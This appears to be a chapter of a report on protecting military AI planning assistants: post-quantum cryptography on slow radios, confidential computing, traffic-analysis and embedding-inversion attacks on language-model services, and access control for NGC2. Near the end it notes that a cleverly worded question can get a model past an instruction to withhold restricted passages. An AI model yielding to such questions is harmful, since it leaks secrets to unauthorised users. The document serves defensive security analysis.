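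The three plans for the bridge lose most of their value by evening, but the same link also carries the brigade's strength, its ammunition state and passages from its standing plans, because retrieval puts them into the prompt. A rule usually credited to the cryptographer Michele Mosca compares three periods: the *x* years for which information must stay secret, the *y* years that the change to new cryptography will take, and the *z* years until a machine can break the current cryptography. If *x* + *y* > *z*, some traffic will become readable too soon. Suppose a contingency plan must stay secret for ten years, the change takes four, and the machine arrives in twelve. If the brigade sends the plan in the last two years before the change is complete, it will become readable before its ten years are up.

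### The American timetable

Post-quantum cryptography means public-key methods that run on ordinary hardware and are designed to resist both ordinary and quantum computers. The US standards institute NIST published the first three standards in August 2024, according to Cloudflare's *NIST’s first post-quantum standards* (2024). ML-KEM lets two stations agree on a key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce signatures.

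The security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In one such problem, the public information is a table of numbers *A* and the result *b* = *As* + *e*, where *s* is the secret and *e* is a set of small random errors. Anyone could find *s* with school algebra if there were no errors, but no known method works with them at the sizes in use. To save space, both standards build *A* from a few repeating patterns, which makes their lattices "structured".

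In September 2022 the NSA announced the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), the list of quantum-resistant algorithms for national security systems. These systems include networks that hold classified information or are otherwise critical to military and intelligence work (NSA, 2022). The suite keeps AES-256 and prescribes the largest versions of the lattice methods, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87. FCW's *How NSA plans to shield high-impact systems against quantum threats* (2022) gave 2030 as the deadline for such networks to change over. From 1 January 2027, new acquisitions for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Because this rule covers only new purchases, a command post will mix old and new equipment for years.

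In a memo of 18 November 2025, reported by MeriTalk, Katie Arrington, then performing the duties of the Pentagon's chief information officer, told every part of the department to name officials to lead the change and to list all the cryptography it uses, including that in mobile phones, door passes and drones. Arrington also banned quantum key distribution, which uses quantum effects to send keys and needs special equipment, unless the department grants an exception.

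In the memo, Arrington also told components to phase out the use of pre-shared keys as a defence against quantum computers by the end of 2030, with an exemption for systems that distributed symmetric keys before 2010. A brigade could load AES keys into its radios by hand before it leaves, so that a quantum computer would have no key exchange to attack. But if each of 40 stations needs a separate key for every other, the staff must manage 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 keys. If all 40 share one key, a single captured radio exposes everybody.

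### The cost on a slow radio

Post-quantum methods often need no more computing time than elliptic curves, but they send far more data. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) gives 2,272 bytes for a key exchange with ML-KEM-768, the middle size, against 64 bytes for a modern elliptic-curve exchange. The difference is negligible on an office network, but a tactical radio may carry only 9.6 kbit/s, or 1,200 bytes a second, and would need about two seconds to send the ML-KEM-768 exchange. CNSA 2.0 requires the larger versions, which send even more data.

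Under NIST's standards, one station in an ML-KEM-1024 exchange sends a 1,568-byte public key, and the other replies with 1,568 bytes that contain the hidden secret. The standards also set an ML-DSA-87 public key at 2,592 bytes and a signature at 4,627. The elliptic-curve figures below are for 256-bit curves, as in NC2S, with public keys in compact form.

| What the stations send | Elliptic curve | Time at 9.6 kbit/s | Post-quantum | Time at 9.6 kbit/s |
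|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key exchange, both directions | 64 bytes | 0.05 s | 3,136 bytes | 2.6 s |
| One public key for signatures | 32 bytes | 0.03 s | 2,592 bytes | 2.2 s |
| One signature | 64 bytes | 0.05 s | 4,627 bytes | 3.9 s |
| Complete mutual handshake | 384 bytes | 0.3 s | 26,828 bytes | 22.4 s |

In the complete handshake, each station sends its public key, the authority's signature on its certificate and its own signature on the exchange. The figures leave out names, dates, packet headers, error correction and waiting time, so a real radio would take longer.

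The radio in the Portuguese tests was slower still, at 3.8 to 5.0 kbit/s. Setting up an NC2S session over it with elliptic curves took about 16 seconds. Nearly all of that was delay on the link, since sending the 384 bytes takes only 0.6 seconds at 5 kbit/s. The post-quantum handshake would take 43 seconds just to send its data, so the whole set-up would take about a minute.

A one-minute handshake is tolerable once when the enemy column is half an hour away, but harder to accept if jamming breaks the link ten times and the stations start from scratch each time. Even at 9.6 kbit/s, ten handshakes take almost four minutes, and the enemy can locate a long transmission more easily than a short one. Once a session is open, the overhead is very small because AES and HMAC add only a few bytes to each message. Signed orders are an exception, because the signature on three 200-word plans is larger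 than the plans themselves, which total about 3,600 bytes.

Engineers can reduce this overhead by having the stations exchange certificates before the mission, when NC2S already requires them to be in one place. The handshake then falls to 12,390 bytes, which takes 10.3 seconds at 9.6 kbit/s. Engineers can also open sessions over a faster link and keep them alive on the radio. These figures are calculated, so both measures still need testing on real radios under jamming.

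### The disclosures of November and December 2026

Late in 2026, AI companies reported mathematical results about both the new cryptography and the old. The results are easy to confuse because they came out within a week of each other.

On 30 November Anthropic published four theoretical papers on lattices, based on findings by an internal Claude model. One contains a quantum algorithm for some of the structured-lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm is faster than every earlier method for very large problems, but much slower for the key sizes in use. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard.

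IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) gives the group's reasons. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack becomes more effective when designers enlarge the blocks of the lattice, but both standards keep the block size at 256 and add more blocks instead. ML-KEM-1024, for example, has four. The group still expects improvements to the attack soon. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones.

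On 2 December the NSA urged owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. MeriTalk notes that these systems include military command and control. The NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies did not name the affected systems, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) points out.

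In a joint statement published by OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI explained what the agencies had meant. They said each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

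The lattice result is therefore a mild reason for caution about the new algorithms, but the weaknesses announced on 5 December are a stronger reason to leave the old ones sooner. The review group advised organisations to continue the transition, because waiting would keep them dependent on systems that are much easier to break. It is unknown whether the weaknesses affect the elliptic curves in designs such as NC2S, or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer to exploit them. If an ordinary computer were enough, attackers could read harvested traffic much earlier than the usual forecasts assume.

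The group also recommended using the highest security level that each application can support, and hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. On a slow radio, adding an elliptic-curve exchange to ML-KEM-1024 adds only 64 bytes, but it gives little extra protection if the curve turns out to be among the weak methods. A hybrid with another post-quantum method would be a better safeguard, but could take many seconds longer.

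### Signatures fixed in hardware

Replacing the encryption in an ordinary program takes a software update. Before a radio or vehicle computer installs an update, it must check that the update comes from the manufacturer. Firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs a device, therefore carries the manufacturer's signature. When the device starts, a small program in permanent memory checks that signature with a public key stored in the chip. This program and the key are the hardware root of trust, and every later check depends on them.

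Manufacturers often make this part unchangeable so that an intruder cannot replace it. If the chip accepts only ECDSA signatures and somebody learns to forge them, the device will accept malicious firmware. The manufacturer may be unable to fix this with an update, because the old check is in permanent memory. Even if the chip allows a change, the manufacturer has to make it before forgery becomes possible, because the update that installs the new check relies on the old signature. A chip designed for 64-byte signatures also may not have enough memory for the new method's 4,627-byte signature.

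The NSA warned in its December advisory that the algorithms in these parts "may be difficult to update throughout a device’s operational lifetime" and that buyers who ignore them may have to replace the hardware, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). CNSA 2.0 put software and firmware signing first for the same reason. The methods it allows for this include LMS and XMSS, whose security depends on hash functions, which compute short fingerprints of data, so the lattice result does not affect them. Each key can sign only a limited number of times, which would be inconvenient for a headquarters that signs orders all day but matters little to a manufacturer that issues a few updates a year.

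The NSA advises owners of equipment already in the field to isolate and monitor whatever they cannot fix at once. An isolated radio is of little use, so the brigade could instead encrypt its messages with post-quantum keys on a newer computer before they reach the old radio. An enemy who took over the radio could not read the plans, but could still silence the radio at 05:45.

### Stored data and the keys themselves

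An offline assistant like the Brazilian Air Force's keeps its documents, embeddings, earlier conversations and model weights on one laptop. An enemy who captures the laptop gets all of them unless the disk is encrypted. AES-256 does this well and would still do so against a quantum computer, because encrypting a disk requires no key exchange. A backup sent to the rear is more exposed if its AES key is protected with RSA or elliptic curves, because an enemy can copy the backup and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break that protection.

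Most systems encrypt the disk with one random key and then encrypt that key with another, which a security chip releases when an officer inserts a card or types a passphrase. The staff can then change the passphrase without re-encrypting the disk. A crew that has to abandon a vehicle can also make the disk unreadable in a moment by erasing every copy of the 32-byte disk key in the vehicle. Overwriting a one-terabyte disk at 500 megabytes a second would take 33 minutes, which the crew may not have. Erasing the key also leaves the brigade without its documents, so the staff must keep a copy of the data or the key where the enemy is unlikely to reach it.

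Disk encryption protects a laptop that is switched off. When the assistant is running at 05:40, the laptop's memory holds the encryption key, the engineers' file and the half-written plans in readable form. The file and plans must be readable because an ordinary language model cannot work on encrypted text.

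## Protecting data while the model is working on it

To process the officer's request, the software turns each piece of it into a number, looks up a list of values for that number and multiplies those values by the language model's weights. AES destroys the patterns this arithmetic needs, so the encrypted forms of "30 tanks" and "31 tanks" have nothing visible in common. The server therefore has to decrypt the request before the model can use it, however strong the encryption on the link.

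The request, the answer, the weights and the KV cache are then all readable in memory, according to Asad and Grunseid (2026) in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The KV cache holds intermediate values so that the model need not compute them again for every new word. In the bridge example, the memory would contain the division's order, the tank company's position and three half-written plans. An administrator of the host operating system could read all of it, as could anyone with access to the hardware or control of the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers.

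To protect data while the model is working on it, a headquarters can keep outsiders away from the machine, use a processor that hides the data from the rest of the machine, or use homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on data that is still encrypted.

### Air gaps and classified clouds

An air gap is the physical separation of a network from the internet and other outside networks. The Brazilian Air Force's offline laptop is a simple example. Nobody can break into it from the internet, but someone has to bring in every new document and model update by hand, and a file on a memory stick can be malicious. An air gap also does not protect data from someone who already has an account on the network, or from an enemy who captures the laptop.

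A cloud can serve many headquarters at once, so the United States grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, defines four Impact Levels in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025):

| Level | Data | Who shares the service |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and unclassified information of low sensitivity | Anyone the provider accepts, over the internet |
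| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret | Mainly US government bodies and their contractors |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal bodies and their contractors |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Federal bodies and their contractors, on separate equipment |

If the brigade's plans were Secret, they would need Level 6. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes the required separation. The equipment must be in a facility approved for classified work and connect only to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network. The provider must keep it physically apart from equipment that serves the public or local governments. But two federal customers with Secret data may share a machine, separated only by software. A fault in that software could expose the brigade's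 prompts to another agency's users.

Levels 5 and 6 require high confidentiality and integrity, but a customer who needs more than the basic standard of availability has to specify it in the contract. A Level 6 service can therefore meet every requirement of its level and still be unavailable when a command post needs it.

Officials also speak of a Level 7. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed in May to supply AI for networks at Levels 6 and 7. DISA's January 2025 guide does not define Level 7 and refers customers with data above Secret to the intelligence agencies, so the term presumably means networks classified above Secret. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* dates the current edition of the guide to December 2025.

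### How ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil

A commercial cloud service needs two approvals before the US military can use it. DISA first judges whether the service is secure enough for a given level and, if so, grants a provisional authorisation. This covers only that service, not the company's other products. An official in the organisation that wants the service must then accept the risk to its data and grant an authority to operate. A headquarters that builds its own planning assistant on an approved cloud must still have the assistant assessed.

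On 9 February, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that it would put ChatGPT on the Pentagon's office AI platform. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI official expected the launch in early July. ChatGPT opened on the platform on 31 August, and the Department of War announced that it was accredited for controlled unclassified information at Level 5.

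An unnamed former defence official who had taken part in such tests described the work to Nextgov. The team has to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, gather the data that the model will use and anticipate what people will ask. While DISA builds this environment, the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. The military version runs separately from the commercial one. This single account gives no results and does not mention any test of whether the model's answers are right, so accreditation should not count as evidence that the model gives good advice.

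According to Military Times, OpenAI says data on the platform stays in the government environment and is not used to train its public or commercial models. Even so, Navy guidance forbids putting personal or health information on it. A staff officer could use the platform to draft a supply request, but not to summarise a casualty list with names and injuries.

### What isolation costs

Users of an isolated platform get new models late. ChatGPT launched on GenAI.mil with GPT-5.4 Terra, although OpenAI's latest model in that line was already GPT-5.6 Terra, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. A person familiar with OpenAI's work said the newer version would follow soon. Security fixes can arrive late for the same reason on a network with no outside connection.

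Isolation also cuts the model off from other software. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an anonymous US official said that 20 minutes of work with a commercial model at home would take four hours on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to other programs or to an inbox, and could not build agents. This is one person's estimate, and the complaint about agents may not apply to everyone, because Pentagon staff were teaching sailors to build them in July. But most of the complaint is about missing connections, which a newer model would not supply. Adding connections would make the platform more useful, but each one would also give an intruder another way in.

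Replacing a model inside classified networks is slow too. After a dispute over the permitted uses of Anthropic's models, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove them. About six months later, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that some 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of who was right in the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind. It is unclear how much of the six months was due to the networks' isolation and how much to contracts and testing.

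Smaller armed forces may have no classified cloud of their own. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, examined whether armies could build language-model tools from Microsoft's commercial cloud services. They concluded that the tools would summarise and draft well, but that "severe concern" remained about access and operational security.

### Trusted execution environments

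Isolation keeps people out of the building or the network, but administrators inside can still read a machine's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that hides data from the rest of the machine while the processor works on it. The processor encrypts everything it writes to the protected memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. The host operating system and the hypervisor never have the key. The hardware also detects changes to the protected memory.

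The command post still needs to know that the distant machine really has such an area and runs the expected software there. It can check this by remote attestation:

1. When the protected area starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in it.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The command post verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
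4. If both are right, the command post sends its documents and the officer's request.

For a language model, the protection must also cover the graphics processor (GPU). Recent Nvidia GPUs provide their own attestation, and the machine encrypts traffic between them and the main processor. Attestation shows which software is running, but that software may still have faults.

The extra encryption slows processing, and published measurements of the slowdown differ widely. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, tested Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 GPU. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, used an H100 in Google's cloud, while Asad and Grunseid used Nvidia's newer B200.

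| Test | Loss of throughput | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues, Intel processor without a GPU | Under 10% | Under 20% per token |
| Chrapek and colleagues, H100 | 4–8% | – |
| Wang and colleagues, H100, model with 7 billion weights | 15% | 22% until the first token |
| Wang and colleagues, H100, model with 30 billion weights | 17% | 28% until the first token |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200, well configured | 1–3% | – |
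| Asad and Grunseid, B200, poorly suited software or workload | 30–40% | – |

Wang and colleagues report throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference in speed by the slower, protected speed, while the table divides it by the normal speed.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in a low figure, but their experiments help explain the spread. The main processor directs the GPU with many small commands. Each takes about 3.5 microseconds to submit normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, where it has to cross an encrypted channel. In an artificial test with about 181 commands per generation step, confidential mode raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software recorded the commands in advance and submitted them as one package, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. Much of the 30–40% loss is therefore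 avoidable, but avoiding it requires someone who knows how to configure the system.

*EnclaveX* (2026) found on Nvidia's H200 that the overhead is high when the system handles few requests at once and the inputs are short, and that it falls as both grow. A brigade has few users, which raises the overhead, but retrieval adds thousands of tokens to each request, which lowers it. Chrapek and colleagues also ran complete retrieval pipelines, including the document database, inside TEEs on ordinary processors and measured an overhead of about 7%. They measured larger losses, of 12–24%, when a model had to be split across two processors.

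Even the worst of these figures would be tolerable at the bridge. If three plans normally take one minute, a 40% loss of throughput raises that to 100 seconds, and the column is half an hour away. Wang and colleagues found a more serious problem under heavy load. The larger model's throughput stopped rising at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 without it. If engineers size a data centre's equipment using tests from a quiet day, it could run short of capacity when every headquarters requests plans at the same time.

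None of these benchmarks shows that the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine, was switched off.

### When the enemy has the machine

Researchers published several physical attacks on TEEs in 2025. Two of them, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, use a device that sits between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to a weakness in how current server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes, so an observer can see when a value repeats and can learn secrets from such patterns without breaking the cipher. An older Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted attacks of this kind. Current server processors would need hardware changes to do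 the same.

SecurityWeek reports that Battering RAM works only with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail affects the latest Intel and AMD trusted execution environments. TEE.fail also undermines the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on the protected area in the main processor. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because its product was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) also considers physical attacks out of scope.

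That position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where guards would notice a stranger tampering with the hardware. It is less reasonable for a command vehicle near a contested bridge, because the crew may have to abandon the vehicle. Given the makers' own statements, a TEE does not justify leaving sensitive data on a machine in such a vehicle.

The crew's best protection is to cut the power and erase the disk key. Ordinary memory loses its contents soon after the power goes, so an enemy who finds the machine switched off has little left to read. It also helps to keep only the documents the mission requires on the machine. Seals and inspections can reveal whether someone has added a device during a repair.

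Capture can also endanger data that was never on the computer. If the enemy can forge a captured computer's attestation, it can pass as trusted, and other headquarters may send it new plans. The staff should therefore revoke a lost computer's certificate immediately, as the Portuguese NC2S system allows, and refuse the computer's attestation even if the signature is valid.

### Adding numbers without reading them

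Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and return an encrypted result. The computer never has the key, so even an enemy who controls it completely cannot read the data. Addition is the easiest case. Suppose the command post wants a server to add 14 tanks and 16 trucks without learning either number:

1. The command post picks two secret random numbers below 100, here 57 and 68.
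2. It adds one to each count and keeps the last two digits. The tanks become 14 + 57 = 71, and the trucks become 16 + 68 = 84.
3. The server adds 71 and 84, keeps the last two digits of 155 and returns 55.
4. The command post subtracts 57 + 68 = 125 from 55, which gives −70, and adds 100. The result is 30 vehicles.

The number 71 gives the server no information, because any number from 0 to 99 could have produced it. This toy method can only add, but a language model also multiplies and applies more complicated functions. Schemes that support these operations hide the data with small random errors, much as ML-KEM does. The errors grow with each operation, so the software must periodically run a very slow step to reduce them before they corrupt the answer.

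Chrapek and colleagues put the overhead at up to 10,000 times in both computing time and data size, and note that even small image-recognition networks took minutes. Researchers have since made large gains with language models. *Cachemir*, a system published in 2026, takes just under 100 seconds on a GPU to generate one token with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. At that rate, three 200-word plans, or about 800 tokens, would take around 22 hours.

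The size of the data is also a problem. At the upper end of that range, a 200-byte request would grow to 2 megabytes. A radio at 9.6 kbit/s would need 28 minutes to send it, and the column would have reached the bridge by then.

Homomorphic encryption also does not reveal tampering. If a hostile server added 10 to its result in the example, the command post would decrypt 40 vehicles and have no sign of the change. A TEE offers weaker secrecy but detects changes to its memory. For now, homomorphic encryption is better suited to small calculations between parties who do not fully trust each other. For instance, allies could total their ammunition without revealing their individual stocks.

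### Packet sizes and timing

An eavesdropper who cannot read the memory or the messages can still see how long each message is and when it was sent. Chatbots make this worse because they stream their answers, sending each small piece of text as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text in each piece but hardly changes its length.

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft showed in *Whisper Leak* (2025) that the sizes and timing of encrypted packets can reveal the topic of a conversation with a language model. They recorded this data from 28 commercial models and trained software to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from unrelated questions. It did so almost perfectly for many of the models. They also estimated how the software would perform with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For many models, every conversation it flagged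 would still be about money laundering, but it would find only 5–20% of the conversations on that topic.

OpenAI and Microsoft have responded by adding random text of varying length to each streamed piece, and Mistral has made a similar change. McDonald and Bar Or tested this kind of padding, along with sending several pieces together and inserting dummy packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely.

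These results come from commercial services on ordinary internet connections. An enemy would need examples from the same model on similar topics, and a military radio that mixes several kinds of traffic would make the pattern harder to recognize. But the enemy may not need to know the topic. If a long encrypted answer reaches the brigade a minute after its drone has flown over the column, the enemy can guess that somebody is planning a response.

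A command post hardly needs streaming, so the server can finish all three plans, pad them to a standard size and send them together. Padding 3,600 bytes to 8,000 raises the sending time at 9.6 kbit/s from 3 seconds to about 7. Hiding the timing is harder, because a radio that transmits dummy traffic all day to conceal when the real messages pass also gives the enemy more time to locate the headquarters. A TEE does not help here, because the packets leave it as soon as the model has produced them.

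### Recovering text from embeddings

The embeddings in the document store can also leak information. They look like gibberish, so an administrator might encrypt the documents but copy the embeddings to a less protected machine to speed up search.

Morris and colleagues showed why this is unsafe in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). Their software guesses the text behind an embedding, computes the embedding of the guess and compares the two embeddings. It then corrects the guess and repeats until the embeddings nearly match. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word. It also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

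Longer passages are harder to recover exactly, and the Brazilian system's passages have 1,024 tokens. But an enemy would need only the bridge's name and load limit from the engineers' file, and a short drone report may fit into 32 tokens. An enemy also needs access to the model that produced the embeddings, but anyone can download BGE-M3, the embedding model the Brazilian system uses.

Embeddings need the same classification and access limits as their text because the text can be recovered from them. Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the embeddings made the text much harder to recover, while search worked almost as well. An enemy who knows about the noise could train software to recover the text despite it, so noise can at most supplement encryption.

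### The methods compared

| Method | What it hides | From whom | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Everything on the network | Outsiders who cannot reach the equipment | Updates by hand, and often smaller or older models |
| Classified cloud (Level 6) | Prompts, documents and answers up to Secret | The public internet and non-federal customers | Lengthy approval, late updates, and a link that an enemy can jam |
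| Trusted execution environment | Data and weights in memory | The cloud's operator, administrators and other customers, but not someone who can open the machine | 1–3% of throughput if well configured, up to 40% if not |
| Homomorphic encryption | The request and the answer, even during computation | Everyone without the key | About 100 seconds per token, much larger messages, and no protection against altered results |
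| Padding and sending answers whole | The length of the answer and the rhythm of its pieces | Eavesdroppers on the link | A few more seconds on a slow radio, and no answer on screen until it is complete |
| Encrypting stored embeddings | The text that someone could recover from them | Anyone who copies the database without its key | More keys to manage, and readable embeddings in memory during each search |

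## Controlling who may see what, and recording it

Encryption keeps an enemy with a radio receiver from reading the brigade's plans, but the system decrypts them for anyone who logs in with a valid account. Armed forces limit what these users may see by clearance, the level of information the government trusts a person with, such as Secret, and by need-to-know, whether the person's present job requires a particular piece of information. A supply clerk and a planner may both hold a Secret clearance, but the clerk does not need to know which bridge the brigade may blow up. If the clerk's account can open the plan anyway, an enemy who steals the clerk's password can read it too.

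### The Army's memo on NGC2

An early version of NGC2, the US Army's new command platform, applied neither test. Anduril led the team that built the prototype under a contract worth about $100 million, and said it had one working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the authorising official who had to judge the prototype's security risk, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* gives the main findings:

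- Any authorised user could reach every application and all data, whatever their clearance or job.
- The platform kept no log of what users did.
- It hosted applications from other companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three others each had more than 200 flaws that somebody still had to assess.

Code scanners flag many things that turn out to be harmless, and nobody had yet sorted the 200, so they were not necessarily worse than the 25. The larger problem was that an intruder could get in through a flaw in one application, reach everything else because access limits were missing, and go unnoticed because there were no logs. Chiulli therefore warned that an adversary could gain "persistent undetectable access". Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quotes Chiulli attributing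 the problems to an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. This does not necessarily contradict the memo, which covered the assembled system and the applications it hosted. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the assessment had helped the Army sort and mitigate the vulnerabilities. According to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, Garciga said that most problems took days or weeks to fix and that one application still needed work.

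The headline of Collins (2025), *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, goes further than Garciga did, because a mitigation may only reduce a risk, for instance by disconnecting a faulty application. dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* reports that a planned exercise went ahead on 15 September without delay. This shows the Army considered the remaining risk acceptable for a test, which is a lower standard than war. None of the replies came with a new assessment that outsiders could check. Even a complete repair could not reveal who had read what during the time the platform kept no logs.

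Anduril's point about snapshots is fair, but it also applies to favourable assessments. MeriTalk reports that personnel staff at a hotel company used WhatsApp with the company's approval. WhatsApp then added an AI assistant, which the company had not approved, and staff uploaded sensitive records through it. In *Outpaced*, a study of how the US government approves software, Carroll (2026) proposes replacing most one-time checks with continuous automated attacks on each system. Slow approval can also lead to deaths. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died while fixes for known faults waited for approval. But Carroll rejects an earlier proposal to skip assessment before deployment, because fining a supplier afterwards does not undo a leak.

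### The record to August 2026

Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors by the summer of 2026. Army officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. The Army turned away vendors that could not meet its requirements. During recent testing, monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an intruder had taken it over.

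Automatic quarantine limits the damage from a bad application, but a false alarm at 05:45 could leave the brigade's staff without their planning assistant, and they would need another way to work. At the July exercise in the Mojave Desert, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of poor connections. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) adds that hardware overheated, and that soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Some applications also failed to show all the data soldiers needed.

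An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves and in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors redesign it so that soldiers log in once while other checks run in the background. This is sensible because people who cannot log in quickly tend to share passwords or leave devices unlocked. But if a soldier hands over a tablet that is still logged in, the next user gets that soldier's access.

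Most of these measures address the unassessed applications in Chiulli's memo. Officials have said much less publicly about whether each user can now access only the data they need, or what the platform logs. Congress also focused on other issues. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a draft defence bill would withhold half of the programme's money until the Army submitted its funding plans, and that Congress wanted the NSA to certify the encryption.

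*Army Modernization* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, gives another reason for caution. It says an Army evaluation of a test in January and February 2026 found progress in every layer of NGC2 but left a review of system vulnerabilities to later tests. The Army has meanwhile begun to expand the programme. Lawrence reports that III Armored Corps is receiving only the communication links and computing equipment, while I Corps is due to get the complete platform, with software deliveries from October. Controls on who sees which data therefore matter first at I Corps.

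### Two officers ask the same question

Attribute-based access control grants access by comparing labels on the data with attributes of the user, which can include nationality, current operation or location. Role-based access control, which dev.ua lists as missing from the NGC2 prototype, is simpler and gives everyone in the same job the same access. In October 2025, about five weeks after the memo, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, still spoke of attribute-based control as a goal. GovCIO Media & Research's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* quotes Rey asking how the Army should tag and label data to protect it.

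In the bridge example, suppose that a brigade planning officer and a liaison officer from an allied army both ask how to stop the column. Both hold a Secret clearance and both work on plans. The system lets a user read a passage only if all three conditions hold:

1. The user's clearance is at least as high as the passage's level.
2. The user's country is on the passage's list of countries.
3. The user has at least one of the tasks for which the passage is meant.

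| Passage | Level | Countries | Tasks | Planning officer | Allied liaison officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division's order | Secret | Both | Planning | Yes | Yes |
| Drone report | Confidential | Both | Planning, intelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Bridge's load limit | Unclassified | Both | Any | Yes | Yes |
| Tank company's position | Secret | Own | Planning | Yes | No |
| Artillery's ammunition state | Secret | Own | Planning, supply | Yes | No |
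| Name of a local informant | Secret | Own | Intelligence | No | No |

The planning officer gets the three plans as before. For the liaison officer, the model can suggest blowing up the bridge but has no basis for suggesting sending the tank company or shelling the road. It might fill this gap by inventing a tank company. The screen should therefore warn that the user's access may have limited the answer, without naming the missing subject, because a notice that two passages about tanks are off limits would itself reveal restricted information.

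The filter has to run before the model receives any passages. If the system gives the model all six passages and instructs it not to tell the liaison officer about the tanks, secrecy depends on the model obeying, and a cleverly worded question may get around the instruction. The filter should also run before the search. If the search first picks twenty passages and the filter then removes seventeen, the liaison officer is left with three, even if the next twenty include several the officer is allowed to read.

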